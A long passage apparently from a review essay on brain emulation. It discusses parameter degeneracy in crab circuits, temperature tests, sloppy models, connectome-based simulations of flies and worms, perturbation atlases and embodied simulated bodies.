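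Two of the conductances explain why. To fire a second spike, a neuron needs enough sodium conductance to start it and enough potassium conductance to bring the voltage back down after the first. A one-spike neuron is therefore low in at least one of the two. In the units Golowasch and colleagues used, one such neuron had a sodium conductance of 400 and a potassium conductance of 20, and another had 50 and 100. A neuron halfway between them would have 225 and 60, which is fairly high in both. Their sample included a neuron with 229 and 60 that fired more than one spike, although its other conductances also differed.

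On a graph of sodium conductance against potassium conductance, the one-spike neurons form an L, and their average falls in the empty space between the arms. Golowasch and colleagues drew 500 more models from within one standard deviation of the average, and only 28 percent of them fired a single spike.

Averaging often does work. In the same study, averaging all the neurons that fired two spikes gave a neuron that fired two, and the same held for neurons that fired more. But a modeller who has sodium measurements from some cells and potassium measurements from others can't tell whether averaging will work, because the L shape only appears when someone measures both in each cell.

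Golowasch and colleagues also suspected that when modellers adjust measured values by hand to make a model work, they may be correcting for the effects of averaging rather than for measurement errors. The Blue Brain team's corrections to published synaptic strengths could be an example.

### What heating a circuit reveals

If two crabs produce the same rhythm with different parameters, a large enough disturbance should affect them differently. Marder's laboratory tested this with heat. Warming speeds up nearly every process in a neuron, but by different amounts. A process's Q10 is the factor by which its rate changes when the temperature rises by 10 °C. Between 11 and 31 °C, a process with a Q10 of 1.5 becomes 2.25 (1.5²) times as fast, while one with a Q10 of 3 becomes 9 times as fast. If the two were in balance at 11 °C, they would be out of balance by a factor of four at 31 °C.

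In *Robustness of a Rhythmic Circuit to Short- and Long-Term Temperature Changes* (2012), Tang, Taylor and colleagues kept crabs in cold, medium or warm water for at least three weeks, then removed the stomach circuit and heated it in steps to 31 °C. Between 7 and 23 °C, the rhythm became about four times as fast, but the cells kept firing at nearly the same points in each cycle, and circuits from the three groups behaved almost identically. Above 23 °C, some circuits kept a regular rhythm up to 31 °C, while others became irregular or stopped, then recovered when cooled.

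In *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013) warmed the pacemaker alone, after using a drug to block its input from the other cells. Of 14 pacemakers, three kept speeding up to the highest temperature, four levelled off or slowed down, and seven stopped. The oscillation faded gradually in some of those seven and ended abruptly in others.

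Rinberg and colleagues reproduced this variety in a simple model. They made 15 versions, varying each of three conductances by up to 7.5 percent from a reference value. All 15 oscillated in much the same way at 11 °C, but behaved very differently from one another at higher temperatures. The researchers hadn't measured all the currents in the real pacemakers, so their conclusion that differences in conductance explain the differences between crabs is an inference. It's a likely explanation, given how much conductances vary in unheated animals.

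An animal's history also affects its neural circuits in ways that an ordinary recording doesn't show. Marder compared experiments from several years and found that the crabs' circuits had lost their rhythm by 31 °C in 2006 and 2016 but kept it in 2012 and 2021, when the sea had been warmer. All the circuits looked normal at 11 °C, the laboratory's usual temperature. A model could match a crab's recordings at 11 °C and still be badly wrong about how that crab responds to heat.

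### Stiff and soft combinations of parameters

In the single-cell example, doubling both the input and the conductance does not change the voltage, so the recording cannot be used to determine their size. More often, a change has a very small effect. Suppose the experimenter injects only 0.02 units of current instead of 2. The two cells then reach 2.02 and 2.01. If each reading has a random error of 0.1, the experimenter would have to average 400 readings to reduce the error to half the difference between the cells.

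A model is called "sloppy" if changing most combinations of its parameters hardly affects its output. Ryan Gutenkunst and colleagues described this pattern in 2007 in models of the chemistry inside cells. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) describes models of neural circuits in the same way, with a few "stiff" combinations that strongly affect the output and many "soft" ones that hardly do.

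The difference can be put in a formula. Close to the best fit, the extra error E that results from changing the parameters is roughly

E = ½ (λ₁d₁² + λ₂d₂² + …)

Each d is the distance moved along one combination of parameters, and the matching λ measures how steeply the error rises in that direction. If the data are too noisy to rule out an extra error of e, the parameters can move up to √(2e/λ) along that combination and still fit the data. If one combination's λ is a million times smaller than another's, the parameters can move a thousand times farther along it.

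More data of the same kind reduce e, which shortens all these distances by the same factor, so the soft combinations stay a thousand times less certain than the stiff ones. A different experiment can change λ, as injecting 2 units of current does in the example.

The parameters in a soft combination can each have a large effect on their own. Changing only the cell's conductance would change its voltage. The conductance can vary unnoticed only if the input varies with it. A modeller therefore can't find soft combinations by changing one parameter at a time and watching for an effect.

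Some predictions don't depend on the soft combinations, and a sloppy model can get these right even though most of its parameters are uncertain. To identify these predictions, modellers can keep the whole range of parameter sets that fit the data, instead of one best set. If every set makes the same prediction, the missing measurements don't affect it. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* describes a method for finding this range and applies it to a 31-parameter model of the crab circuit.

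Liu's work on the fly shows the risk of skipping this step. Researchers often claim that a piece of wiring matters because a model with the real connectome outperforms one with shuffled connections. But they usually choose the unmeasured parameters to make the real wiring work, then use the same values for the shuffled version. Liu simulated the fly's centre for learning about smells with 200 different combinations of seven unmeasured parameters. One claim about the wiring held up however Liu chose the parameters: learning works better when the dopamine neurons for reward and for punishment have separate targets.

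Another claim that didn't hold up concerned the outputs of the Kenyon cells, the neurons that represent smells. When Liu tuned each wiring separately, memory was more accurate with the real outputs than with shuffled ones, by 0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When Liu allowed only parameter values consistent with other measurements, memory was less accurate with the real outputs, also by 0.09. The result depended mainly on what share of the active Kenyon cells belonged to one subtype. Imaging suggests that the share is about 44 percent, but with that value, the model with the real wiring didn't learn at all. Since flies do learn, the model must be missing something, and the comparison is only weak evidence about whether the real wiring is better.

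### What a connectome and a few recordings can settle

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how much models that fit the same data can still differ when the wiring is known. One simulated network, the "teacher", stood in for a brain with a known connectome. A second network, the "student", had the same wiring but not the properties of the teacher's individual neurons. They trained the student to match the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also predicted the activity of the rest.

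In a simple network of this kind, the activity r of neuron i is

r_i = f(g_i × (the sum over all inputs j of W_ij × r_j) + b_i)

W_ij is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, g_i is the neuron's gain (how strongly it responds to input), b_i is its bias (how active it would be without input), and f is a fixed curve. The student is given every W but has to learn every g and b. A network of 1,000 neurons has up to a million connections but only 2,000 gains and biases, so knowing the wiring removes most of the unknowns. But networks with the same wiring can still be silent or very active, depending on their gains and biases.

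Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that the student could predict the activity of unrecorded neurons well above chance after training on only a few recorded ones. Without the connectome, the student failed to predict them. The number of recorded neurons it needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, which is the number of independent patterns needed to describe what all the neurons do. If the activity of 1,000 neurons is a mixture of five patterns, the number to record depends on the number of patterns rather than the number of neurons. Two of the teachers had wiring from real connectomes, one from a circuit that controls movement in fly larvae and one from the adult fly's compass, which tracks the direction the fly is facing. Their theory also estimates which neurons an experimenter should record first.

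This is encouraging for larger brains, where researchers can map far more neurons than they can record. But the student had a perfect copy of the wiring and equations of the same form as the teacher's, and no modeller of a real brain has either. Predicting the activity of unrecorded neurons is also easier than predicting what happens when an experimenter switches some neurons off. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* (2026) reports that generic networks fitted to recordings predict these effects poorly.

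### Why agreement with data can't prove a model true

Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in a 1994 paper on computer models in the earth sciences that agreement with data doesn't prove a model is true. A true model's predictions will agree with the data, but a false model can make the same predictions. Two mistakes in a model may also cancel each other out.

They thought the problem was unavoidable for open systems, which are affected by things that the model leaves out or that nobody has fully measured. Groundwater is an example, since it depends on rock that no one has drilled. Agreement with data can make a model of such a system more believable but can't establish that the model is true.

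Brains are open systems in this sense. Hormones, temperature and the state of the body all affect them, and a recording captures only a few of these influences. Temperature was one such influence in the crab experiments. A model fitted at 11 °C might leave out temperature and match every recording made at 11 °C, but fail to match recordings made in warmer water.

The argument applies to every scientific theory, so it isn't a reason to distrust brain models in particular. It's a better reason to ask how many rival models a test has ruled out. In the single-cell example, one injection of current ruled out every wrong combination of input and conductance. Nobody has done anything comparable for a whole brain, and a model that matches a recording well may still have an enormous number of rivals.

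### Whether degeneracy makes emulation easier

Degeneracy might help people build an emulation, because if many sets of parameters produce the right behaviour, they need to find only one. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* takes a similar view. It proposes inferring neurons' parameters from detailed images that also show their molecules, and it treats each set of inferred values as representing a class of equivalent sets. On this view, modellers should judge a set by its predictions, and the individual values don't have to correspond to particular quantities in the cell.

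The stomach circuit gives this reply some support, since a random combination of values had about a 1 in 45 chance of producing a realistic rhythm. But if builders chose random values for ten such circuits, and each worked or failed independently, the chance of all ten working would be less than 1 in 10^16. Builders would have to check each circuit against recordings as they went, and for most of the brain those recordings don't exist.

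Parameter sets that are equivalent in one situation may also differ in another. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) warns that neurons that behave alike in isolation can respond very differently to the same disturbance. In *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, Alonso and Marder (2020) found that a model of the crab circuit could be resistant to a drug at one temperature and sensitive to it at another. This is a serious problem for clinicians who hope to try out treatments on a simulation, because a model that matches a patient only under normal conditions could easily be wrong about what a drug does to that patient's brain.

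Testing under more conditions removes some of the wrong parameter sets. Prinz and colleagues suggest that fewer of their circuits would remain if each also had to work in the presence of neuromodulators, and Marder notes that random searches rarely find sets that tolerate temperature changes. If builders tested enough conditions, the remaining sets might behave the same in every situation the builders cared about. The reply would then be correct, but the builders would need to know in advance which situations matter to them.

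Copying a particular individual is even harder. A model that produces a normal pyloric rhythm might meet Sandberg and Bostrom's standard for a species-generic emulation, at least for this circuit. But it could have the parameters of a crab whose rhythm stops at 27 °C, even if the builders meant to copy a crab whose rhythm continues at 31 °C.

Parts from different individuals may not work together either. *Pursuit of biomarkers of brain diseases* (2025) describes two artificial networks, each with a core and an output stage trained to work with it. Both networks worked, with errors of 4.3 and 5.1. When the researchers connected the first network's core to the second network's output stage, the error rose to 61.3, because each output stage could use only the activity of the core it was trained with.

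The fly's compass is a more realistic test, because researchers have mapped it in several flies. In *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, Yad and Nabila (2026) trained networks with the wiring of four flies to remember a direction. The networks were off by 0.3 to 1.6 degrees on the wiring they were trained with. When the trained parameters were moved to another fly's wiring, the typical error was between 82 and 92 degrees, close to the 90 degrees expected from guessing. The networks were so finely balanced that changing all the connection strengths by 1 percent raised the error to between 10 and 28 degrees.

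Yad and Nabila then tried to repair the transfers by refitting about 30 gains, one for each cell type. For this they used networks trained with added noise, which tolerate changes better but are less precise. They also compared different maps of the same fly.

| New wiring | Typical error before refitting | Typical error after refitting | Transfers with an error below 30° after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
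| Same fly, connections filtered differently | 45° | 8° | 92% |
| Same fly, synapses detected by different software | 83° | 61° | 33% |
| Different fly | 88° | 57° | 21% |

All four flies' wiring could support a working compass, but each wiring needed its own parameters, and 30 adjustments were rarely enough to convert one set into another. The middle row may be the most worrying for modellers, because changing only the software for the same fly did about as much damage as switching to another fly. Parameters fitted to an imperfect map partly compensate for its errors, so they may differ from the fly's own even when the model works perfectly.

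The extreme sensitivity is probably more a property of the trained networks than of flies, and a more robust model might transfer better. But robustness to small errors would not recover features specific to one individual. If a memory never affects the activity that researchers record, a model can fit the whole recording without containing the memory, just as the language model trained on a diary had no information about events the diary left out.

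### Testing methods on artificial brains

To find out whether a method recovers the right parameters, researchers need a brain whose parameters they already know. The Carboncopies Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes whole brain emulation, plans to provide simulated ones. The foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025) describes its Brain Emulation Challenge, which had not yet launched in December 2025. The organisers generate a simulated brain and produce from it the kinds of data researchers would collect from a real one. Competitors use the data to reconstruct the brain, and the organisers compare the result with the original.

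Because the organisers know the true values, they can distinguish a model that has found them from one that only reproduces the activity. They could also heat the artificial brain, silence any of its neurons or run it again from the same starting state, and check whether the reconstruction still behaves as the artificial brain does. If two methods match the recordings equally well, such tests could show which came closer to the original.

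The foundation hopes the challenge will advance brain emulation as shared datasets advanced image recognition. But at a workshop it held in February 2025, Konrad Kording, co-author of the microprocessor study, argued that working out function from brain data is fundamentally hard, especially on a large scale, and may require new molecular measurements. Artificial brains could also help test whether such measurements are needed, if the organisers gave competitors molecular data for some brains and withheld them for others.

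An artificial brain contains only what its makers put in. If they leave out neuromodulators, a method that ignores neuromodulators will perform no worse for it. A method that assumes the same neuron equations as the makers has an unfair advantage, like the student network that shared its teacher's equations. So failure in the challenge would be strong evidence against a method, at least if the artificial brain is simpler than a real one, but a method that succeeded would still have to succeed on living tissue.

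## Testing a simulation by switching neurons on and off

A recording shows which neurons are active together, but not which ones make the others fire. To find that out, experimenters have to change one neuron's activity and watch the rest. They usually do this with optogenetics, in which they give an animal a gene for a light-sensitive protein that only chosen neurons make. In flies, one such protein excites the neurons under red light, and another silences them under green light. A modeller can run the same experiment in a simulation by forcing a model neuron to fire or deleting its output.

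### Why interventions are a stricter test

In the earlier example, an unrecorded neuron, C, drives both A and B, so a model wrongly learns that A drives B. If an experimenter uses light to make A fire at random moments, the model predicts that B will fire each time. In the animal, B fires only when C is active, so the prediction fails.

Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, tried this on a simulated network of 100 neurons with simple linear rules. When they reconstructed the network from its activity, longer recordings improved the predictions somewhat, but stimulating neurons during the recording improved them far more.

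An intervention can still be an easy test. If most neurons have no visible effect when switched on, a model that always predicts no effect will usually be right.

### From sugar to the proboscis

The fly model of Shiu and colleagues, with its identical constants for every neuron, has faced more tests of this kind than most. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the mouthpart it feeds with. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment, so experimenters can judge whether MN9 is firing by watching the fly. (The simulated fly in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) runs on this model and also reads feeding from MN9.)

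To simulate the taste of sugar, the modellers make the sugar-sensing neurons on one side of the proboscis fire, for example 100 times a second. These neurons send their axons to the brain's main taste centre. From there, the signal spreads through several layers of cells to neurons such as Roundup, which connect directly to MN9. Of the 127,400 model neurons, only 45 respond when the sugar neurons fire 10 times a second, and only 455 respond at 200 times a second. The MN9 on the opposite side of the head fires more than the one on the same side, which fits the way a fly bends its proboscis towards food.

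Shiu and colleagues chose the strength of a synapse, their one free parameter, so that sugar neurons firing 100 times a second would drive MN9 to about 80 percent of its maximum. The fact that MN9 fires at all is therefore not a prediction. They also shuffled the connection strengths, and MN9 then fired in only 1 of 100 simulations, whereas it fired in all of them with the correct wiring. But this comparison has the weakness Liu found in similar claims, because the team tuned the synapses to the real wiring and kept the same value for the shuffled versions.

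The model's predictions about individual neurons are better evidence. The team switched on each of the 200 model neurons that responded most to sugar, and found 47 that could make MN9 fire. They then silenced neurons one at a time while the sugar neurons were firing, and for 14 of the 47, this cut MN9's firing by at least a fifth. The table compares predictions like these with experiments on living flies, including some from the team's earlier work.

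| Question put to the model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Do ten cell types known to respond to sugar respond in the model? | 10 of 10 |
| Does switching on each of those ten make MN9 fire? | 8 of 10 |
| Does silencing the five that flies need for the sugar response weaken it by a fifth? | 3 of 5 |
| Which of 106 cell types in the feeding region make MN9 fire when switched on? | 101 of 106 |
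| Does silencing each of 11 cell types weaken the response to water? | 9 of 11 |

Two of the misses have likely explanations. In flies, switching on a neuron called Phantom extends the proboscis, but in the model it does nothing. Phantom inhibits a neuron called Scapula, which inhibits Roundup. In a living fly, Phantom may work by stopping Scapula from inhibiting Roundup. In the model, Scapula is already silent, because no neuron fires without input.

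The model also failed to predict that flies need a neuron called Usnea to respond to sugar. The team suspected that Usnea uses neuropeptides, so they suppressed a gene that cells need to process neuropeptides, but only in Usnea. The flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. The model doesn't include neuropeptides, so it couldn't have predicted Usnea's role.

The most impressive correct predictions were new discoveries. Researchers had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would inhibit MN9, though not enough to stop it responding to a strong sugar solution. When the team switched the neurons on in living flies, fewer flies extended their proboscis to a weak sugar solution, but they still responded to a strong one.

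The model also did well on a separate circuit that makes flies groom their antennae. Two groups of touch neurons connect directly to the same cell, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly excite the cell, which you wouldn't expect from the synapse counts alone, and calcium imaging confirmed this.

### What the 91 and 95 percent figures count

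The 91 and 95 percent accuracy figures given for the fly model measure different things. Of the 164 predictions the team could test, 91 percent agreed with experiments. The screen of cell types in the feeding region accounts for 106 of those predictions. Without the screen, the figure falls to 84 percent, or about 49 of 58.

The 95 percent figure covers only the screen, where 101 of 106 predictions were correct. Of the 11 cell types that the model predicted would make MN9 fire, 10 moved the proboscis, as did 4 of the 95 that it predicted would not. Since only 14 of the 106 cell types moved the proboscis, always predicting "no" would have scored 87 percent. The model's success in finding 10 of those 14 with one false alarm is more informative, because guessing would almost never achieve that.

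Shiu and colleagues report that 95 percent of the model's predictions stayed the same when they made every synapse 30 percent stronger. This is a comparison of the model with itself, not a measure of its accuracy.

When the team made synapses 30 percent weaker and raised the sensory input to compensate, accuracy fell only from 91 to 85 percent, but the water-sensing neurons still lost much of their effect on MN9. The assumption that glutamate is inhibitory mattered more. When the team made glutamate excitatory instead, bitter and Ir94e neurons no longer inhibited MN9, and the rate of false alarms in the screen rose from 1 to 16 percent.

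Nearly all these predictions are about whether a neuron matters. Shiu and colleagues say that the model's firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. They also chose circuits with well-known inputs and outputs, so we can infer little from the 91 percent score about how well the model would do on memory or sleep.

### A candidate circuit for walking

In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking* (2025), Pugliese, Chou and colleagues used simulated interventions to search for a circuit that generates the rhythm of walking. A central pattern generator is a group of neurons that produces a rhythm without rhythmic input, like the crab's stomach circuit. Biologists had long thought that such circuits drive walking, but hadn't identified the neurons in any animal.

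The model simulates the 4,604 neurons in the part of the nerve cord that controls the front legs. Each neuron has four unmeasured properties, including its threshold and time constant. The team drew each neuron's values at random from plausible ranges and repeated the simulation many times, drawing new values each time. A result that appears in most of the runs probably doesn't depend on the missing measurements, at least if the ranges are right.

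The team first switched on each of the 933 excitatory neurons that carry signals down from the brain, with 16 random draws for each. Only 37 scored above 0.5 for the rhythm they produced in the leg's motor neurons, where 1 is perfectly regular. The high-scoring neurons included DNg100, which was already known to make even headless flies walk, and DNb08, which had no known function.

To find out which cells produced the rhythm, the researchers kept DNg100 active and removed the other neurons one at a time. They put a neuron back only if the rhythm stopped without it, and continued until they couldn't remove any more. In 62 percent of 1,024 runs, the same three neurons remained: two excitatory cells, E1 and E2, and an inhibitory cell, I1. DNg100 excites E1, which excites E2, which excites I1. After a short delay, I1 shuts down both excitatory cells and so loses its own input. E1 can then fire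 again, and the cycle repeats.

In a second connectome, from a female fly, the most common result was a circuit of four neurons that included E1 and E2 but a different inhibitory cell. Silencing E1 or E2 stopped the rhythm in both versions of the full model. The rhythm continued when I1 was silenced because other inhibitory cells took over its role. The model's predictions about E1 and E2 are therefore much more specific than its prediction about I1.

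Pugliese and colleagues tested two of the model's predictions in headless flies. The first was that activating DNg100 more strongly would speed up stepping. In seven flies, stepping was faster under bright light than under dim light, but the difference between medium and bright light could easily have been due to chance. The second was that activating DNb08 would produce a rhythm. In ten flies, it produced rhythmic leg movements, though they looked more like the searching movements an insect makes when its feet lose contact with the ground than like walking.

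The DNb08 result is a success because nobody had known what the neuron did. But neither experiment manipulated E1, E2 or I1. The obvious test is to silence E1 or E2 in a living fly while DNg100 is active and see whether the legs stop. Pugliese and colleagues left this as a prediction because it required new strains of fly in which only those cells respond to light. Their experiments also used only neurons that the model predicted would produce a rhythm, so, unlike the feeding screen, they can't show how many relevant neurons the model missed.

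The model doesn't coordinate the left and right legs, and some muscles that flies probably use in walking stay inactive. The three-neuron circuit doesn't speed up when DNg100 fires faster, although the full network does. The team notes that it counted any regular rhythm as a success, which is a fairly lenient standard.

### Measuring how signals travel through a worm

Researchers have applied the same kind of intervention to most of the neurons in the worm's head. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) engineered worms whose neurons each contained a light-sensitive protein, a calcium indicator and coloured markers that identify the cell. They held each worm still and focused a laser on a spot the size of one neuron for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. They recorded the other neurons for 30 seconds before moving on to another target, and repeated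 this for up to 40 minutes per worm.

By combining data from 113 worms, the team measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66 percent of all possible pairs in the head. They measured some pairs only once and others as many as 59 times. In 1,310 pairs, or 6 percent of those measured, the second neuron responded consistently enough to pass a strict statistical test, and the team called these pairs functionally connected. The other 94 percent can't all be counted as unconnected, because the data were inconclusive for many of them. A functional connection may also be indirect, with the signal passing through other neurons.

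The team simulated the connectome, using gene expression to estimate the sign of each connection and standard assumptions about how the cells behave. They then stimulated each model neuron to predict how the others would respond. Pairs of neurons with a larger predicted response tended to have a larger measured one. But the explained variance across all pairs was below zero, so the predictions did worse than assuming the same average response for every pair. The team then had a computer choose the best strength and sign for every existing connection. The fit improved but was still poor.

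Some signals, including neuropeptides released outside synapses, don't travel through the wiring. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that can't release transmitters from the vesicles that carry these signals. A smaller share of neuron pairs was functionally connected in the mutants than in normal worms. One neuron, RID, has only a few weak outgoing synapses, and the wiring model predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but their responses were weaker or absent in the mutants. All three have receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes.

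The team found 53 pairs that had a functional connection in normal worms and none in the mutants, and so may communicate only outside synapses. These signals were about as fast as the others, so a modeller can't treat them as a slow background influence. More pairs probably use such signals, because the screen misses any pair that also communicates through synapses.

But signals outside synapses can't be the whole explanation, because the mutants' responses matched the wiring only slightly better and the match was still poor. The simulation could have had the wrong time constants or thresholds. Responses also varied between trials, sometimes in sign, probably because the worm's internal state changed. The engineered worms weren't entirely normal either, and crawled at about a seventh of the usual speed. Still, many pairs of neurons with a direct synapse showed no functional connection, a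 finding that doesn't depend on any simulation.

Randi and colleagues also used the atlas's measured responses to predict which neurons would be active together in unstimulated worms. These predictions were better than those based on either the synapse counts or the wiring simulation. Some of the advantage came from fitting, because the researchers got their best result by driving six neurons they had selected to improve the prediction.

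### Models that use the atlas

Later modellers can use the atlas either to set a model's parameters or to test it. *Causal-fate dynamics of unrealized influence* (2026) uses the atlas to fit the last step of a connectome-based worm model, the readout, which turns the model's activity into predicted responses. Agreement with the atlas therefore can't count as an independent test of the model.

*A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) models the neurons that switch a worm between crawling forwards and backwards. The modellers stimulated these neurons one at a time and compared the resulting map of responses with the atlas from living worms. An earlier version, *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025), describes about 15 such neurons, driven by more than 100 others, with parameters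 constrained by recordings of the whole brain.

This is a better use of the atlas, but the two maps don't measure quite the same thing. The modellers cut off all other input and waited for each neuron to settle at a steady level during stimulation. For the atlas, the experimenters gave a neuron a brief pulse in a brain that was already active, then averaged activity over the next 30 seconds. The comparison can test whether the model has the right signs, but it is a much weaker test of strength or timing.

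### The plan to measure every causal link

The atlas gives the average effect of one neuron on another. Haspel and colleagues also want to know how each neuron responds to combinations of inputs, because two inputs together may have an effect that neither has alone. They propose measuring an input–output function for each of the worm's 302 neurons and for its muscles. These functions would serve the same purpose for the worm as the transistor's rule did for the copied microprocessor, though each cell might need its own rule.

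In one version of the plan, a machine would place ten paralysed worms side by side under a microscope. Each neuron would have a 1 in 150 chance of making the light-sensitive protein, so on average two neurons per worm would respond to a flash. The experimenters could therefore illuminate the whole animal without aiming at single cells. Every worm has the same set of neurons, and coloured markers would identify them, so the experimenters could pool results from thousands of animals.

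Haspel and colleagues estimate that one set-up could process about 50,000 worms a year, enough to cover the roughly 90,000 pairs. They also estimate, with a lot of uncertainty, that a model would need about 900,000 seconds of recording, such as 1,000 seconds from each of 900 worms. That total is 250 hours, which they mistakenly give as 250 days.

They also claim that the approach can sample all combinations of the neurons that feed into a cell, which seems too optimistic for the design just described. Any particular pair of neurons would respond to light together in only 1 of 22,500 worms (150 × 150), so a year's 50,000 worms would include about two examples. The expected number for any particular group of three is 0.015. A neuron with 20 inputs has about a million combinations of active and inactive inputs, so a fitted model would have to extrapolate to nearly all of them from a small sample.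 That may work if neurons combine their inputs in simple ways, but nobody knows yet whether they do.

Edward Boyden and Konrad Kording, who co-wrote the proposal, returned to the idea in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (The Transmitter, 2025). They say that existing worm data are too sparse to build such a model, and that the data on wiring, molecules and activity come from different animals. They want to stimulate each worm's neurons and record their activity, then map the same worm's wiring and molecules. To test the resulting model, they would remove an ion channel or stimulate a neuron in the simulation, do the same to a living worm, and compare the results.

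Haspel and colleagues would consider a simulation successful if a group of perhaps 1,000 simulated worms, with natural variation between them, reacted to any stimulation as a group of real worms would. Their standard excludes learning, which takes longer than their recordings, so a model could meet it without being able to remember anything.

### Why the method doesn't scale to mammals

At one neuron every 30 seconds, the rate Randi and colleagues used, stimulating each of a mouse's 70 million neurons once would take about 67 years. Experimenters could stimulate many neurons at once, but they would then need far more trials to separate the effects. They also can't divide the work among thousands of mice, because a neuron in one mouse has no exact counterpart in another. Light reaches only the outer part of the brain, so nobody can record all the inputs to even one neuron. Haspel and colleagues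 accept that the method looks infeasible for the human cortex, where a neuron has around 10,000 inputs.

They propose learning how structure determines function in the worm, then applying this to larger brains. Researchers would combine the measured input–output functions with maps of each cell's wiring and key molecules, and look for a rule that predicts the functions from the maps. If the rule held in mammals, they could predict these functions from a map of the mammal's brain alone. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend a similar "detail-first" strategy that also includes the fly and the larval zebrafish. They describe inferring function directly from structure as an unsolved problem.

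Such a rule should be tested on whole types of neuron left out of the training data, to see if it can predict their effects from their structure and molecules alone. Testing it only on new worms isn't enough, because all worms have the same neurons. A model could memorise that RID excites URX, for example, without learning which molecules make it do so, and it would be useless in a mouse, which has no RID. The rule should also use the differences between two worms' maps to predict how the worms differ, or it couldn't help anyone copy an individual.

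The rule would then have to work in another species. Unlike most mammalian neurons, most worm neurons don't fire spikes, and Randi and colleagues suggest that neuropeptides may act more slowly or weakly across a larger brain. The fly would be a good place to start, because the feeding experiments already provide results to check the rule against. Given the molecules in Usnea and Phantom, a good rule should predict the effects that the fly model missed. In a mouse, researchers could stimulate some neurons in a small patch of cortex, map the patch afterwards, and check whether the rule predicts the recorded responses. If it failed there, a map of the whole mouse brain wouldn't be enough to build a working model.

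## Testing a simulated brain by the behaviour of a simulated body

Experimenters can tell that MN9 is firing in a living fly because the proboscis moves. A brain model has no body, so researchers have to connect it to a simulated one to see how it behaves. The most demanding version of this test is the "embodied Turing test". As *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes it, a virtual animal passes if observers can't distinguish it from a living one in a virtual environment.

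Behaviour is an attractive test because it is easy to film, whereas nobody can yet record every neuron in a fly's brain. But a simulated body needs several parts that no connectome supplies, and these parts, rather than the simulated brain, can produce most of the behaviour.

### How the loop works

An embodied model repeats four steps. Let b be the state of the body, including the position of every joint, and x the state of the brain model. In each cycle, the computer calculates:

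- the sensory input, s = E(b)
- the new state of the brain model, x′ = F(x, s)
- the motor command, m = D(x′)
- the new state of the body, b′ = P(b, m)

The encoder, E, turns events such as a foot touching sugar into activity in sensory neurons. F is the brain model. The decoder, D, turns the activity of some neurons into commands for the body. P is a physics engine, a program that calculates how a body moves under forces such as gravity and friction. A connectome constrains only F. Modellers have to write E and D by hand or train them, and some also give the body a controller that can already walk and needs only a signal to start.

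A trained decoder can do a lot with very little. Suppose the brain model contains two neurons whose activity follows sin ωt and cos ωt, which are identical waves a quarter of a cycle apart. A leg joint that should swing with size A and timing φ needs the signal

A sin(ωt + φ) = (A cos φ) × sin ωt + (A sin φ) × cos ωt

So the decoder needs two numbers for each joint, or 84 for 42 joints. Flies walk by alternating two sets of three legs, and the decoder can put a joint half a cycle out of step by reversing the sign of both its numbers. Real joints don't trace perfect sine waves, but a decoder that can multiply signals can make the faster waves it needs to correct the shape, since sin 2ωt = 2 sin ωt cos ωt. Two neurons that supply the sine and cosine would therefore be enough to imitate a fly's leg movements fairly well at a steady pace, whatever animal the neurons came from.

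### BAAIWorm

Mengdi Zhao, Lei Ma and colleagues closed this loop for the worm in 2024 with a model called BAAIWorm. Each neuron in the model has several compartments, with synapses and gap junctions placed along its branches. The team repeatedly adjusted the model's parameters, including the strengths and delays of its connections, until its electrical activity matched measurements from worms, according to the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*. Zanichelli and colleagues report that recordings from inside single cells were available to check only five of the neurons.

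The Center describes the network as the worm's entire nervous system of 302 neurons. But Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), including Zhao, reuse the model in *A Biophysically Detailed C. elegans Circuit as a Task-Agnostic Dynamical Core* and count 136 neurons (15 sensory neurons, 41 interneurons and 80 motor neurons), with 1,115 chemical synapses and 786 gap junctions. The lower figure is probably right, since it comes with a full breakdown. If so, the model leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons.

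The body consists of 3,341 small tetrahedral blocks and 96 muscles, and it swims in a simulated fluid. The concentration of food around the worm drives its sensory neurons, the neurons drive the muscles, and the worm's movement changes the concentration around it. In this loop, the model moved towards food in zigzags. The review *The embodied brain* (2026) reports that experimenters had also seen this in living worms.

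This is a reasonable success, but moving towards food is a single behaviour, and a short program could also produce it by turning the worm whenever the concentration fell. The team also altered connections in the model and the simulated worm's movement changed, which shows that the movement depends on the model's wiring. To test whether a real worm's movement depends on its wiring in the same way, researchers would have to make the same changes in living worms and compare the results.

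Qian and colleagues connected the same circuit to a robot arm without changing its synaptic strengths. A trained encoder compressed the camera's images into 15 currents, one for each sensory neuron, and a trained decoder turned the voltages of the 80 motor neurons into arm movements. The arm pushed a cup successfully in 18 of 20 trials, and in 15 or 16 of 20 when the researchers added noise to the image, turned off lights, changed the background or moved the objects. When they replaced the worm circuit with generic networks and retrained the encoder and decoder, the arm did much worse under these disturbances.

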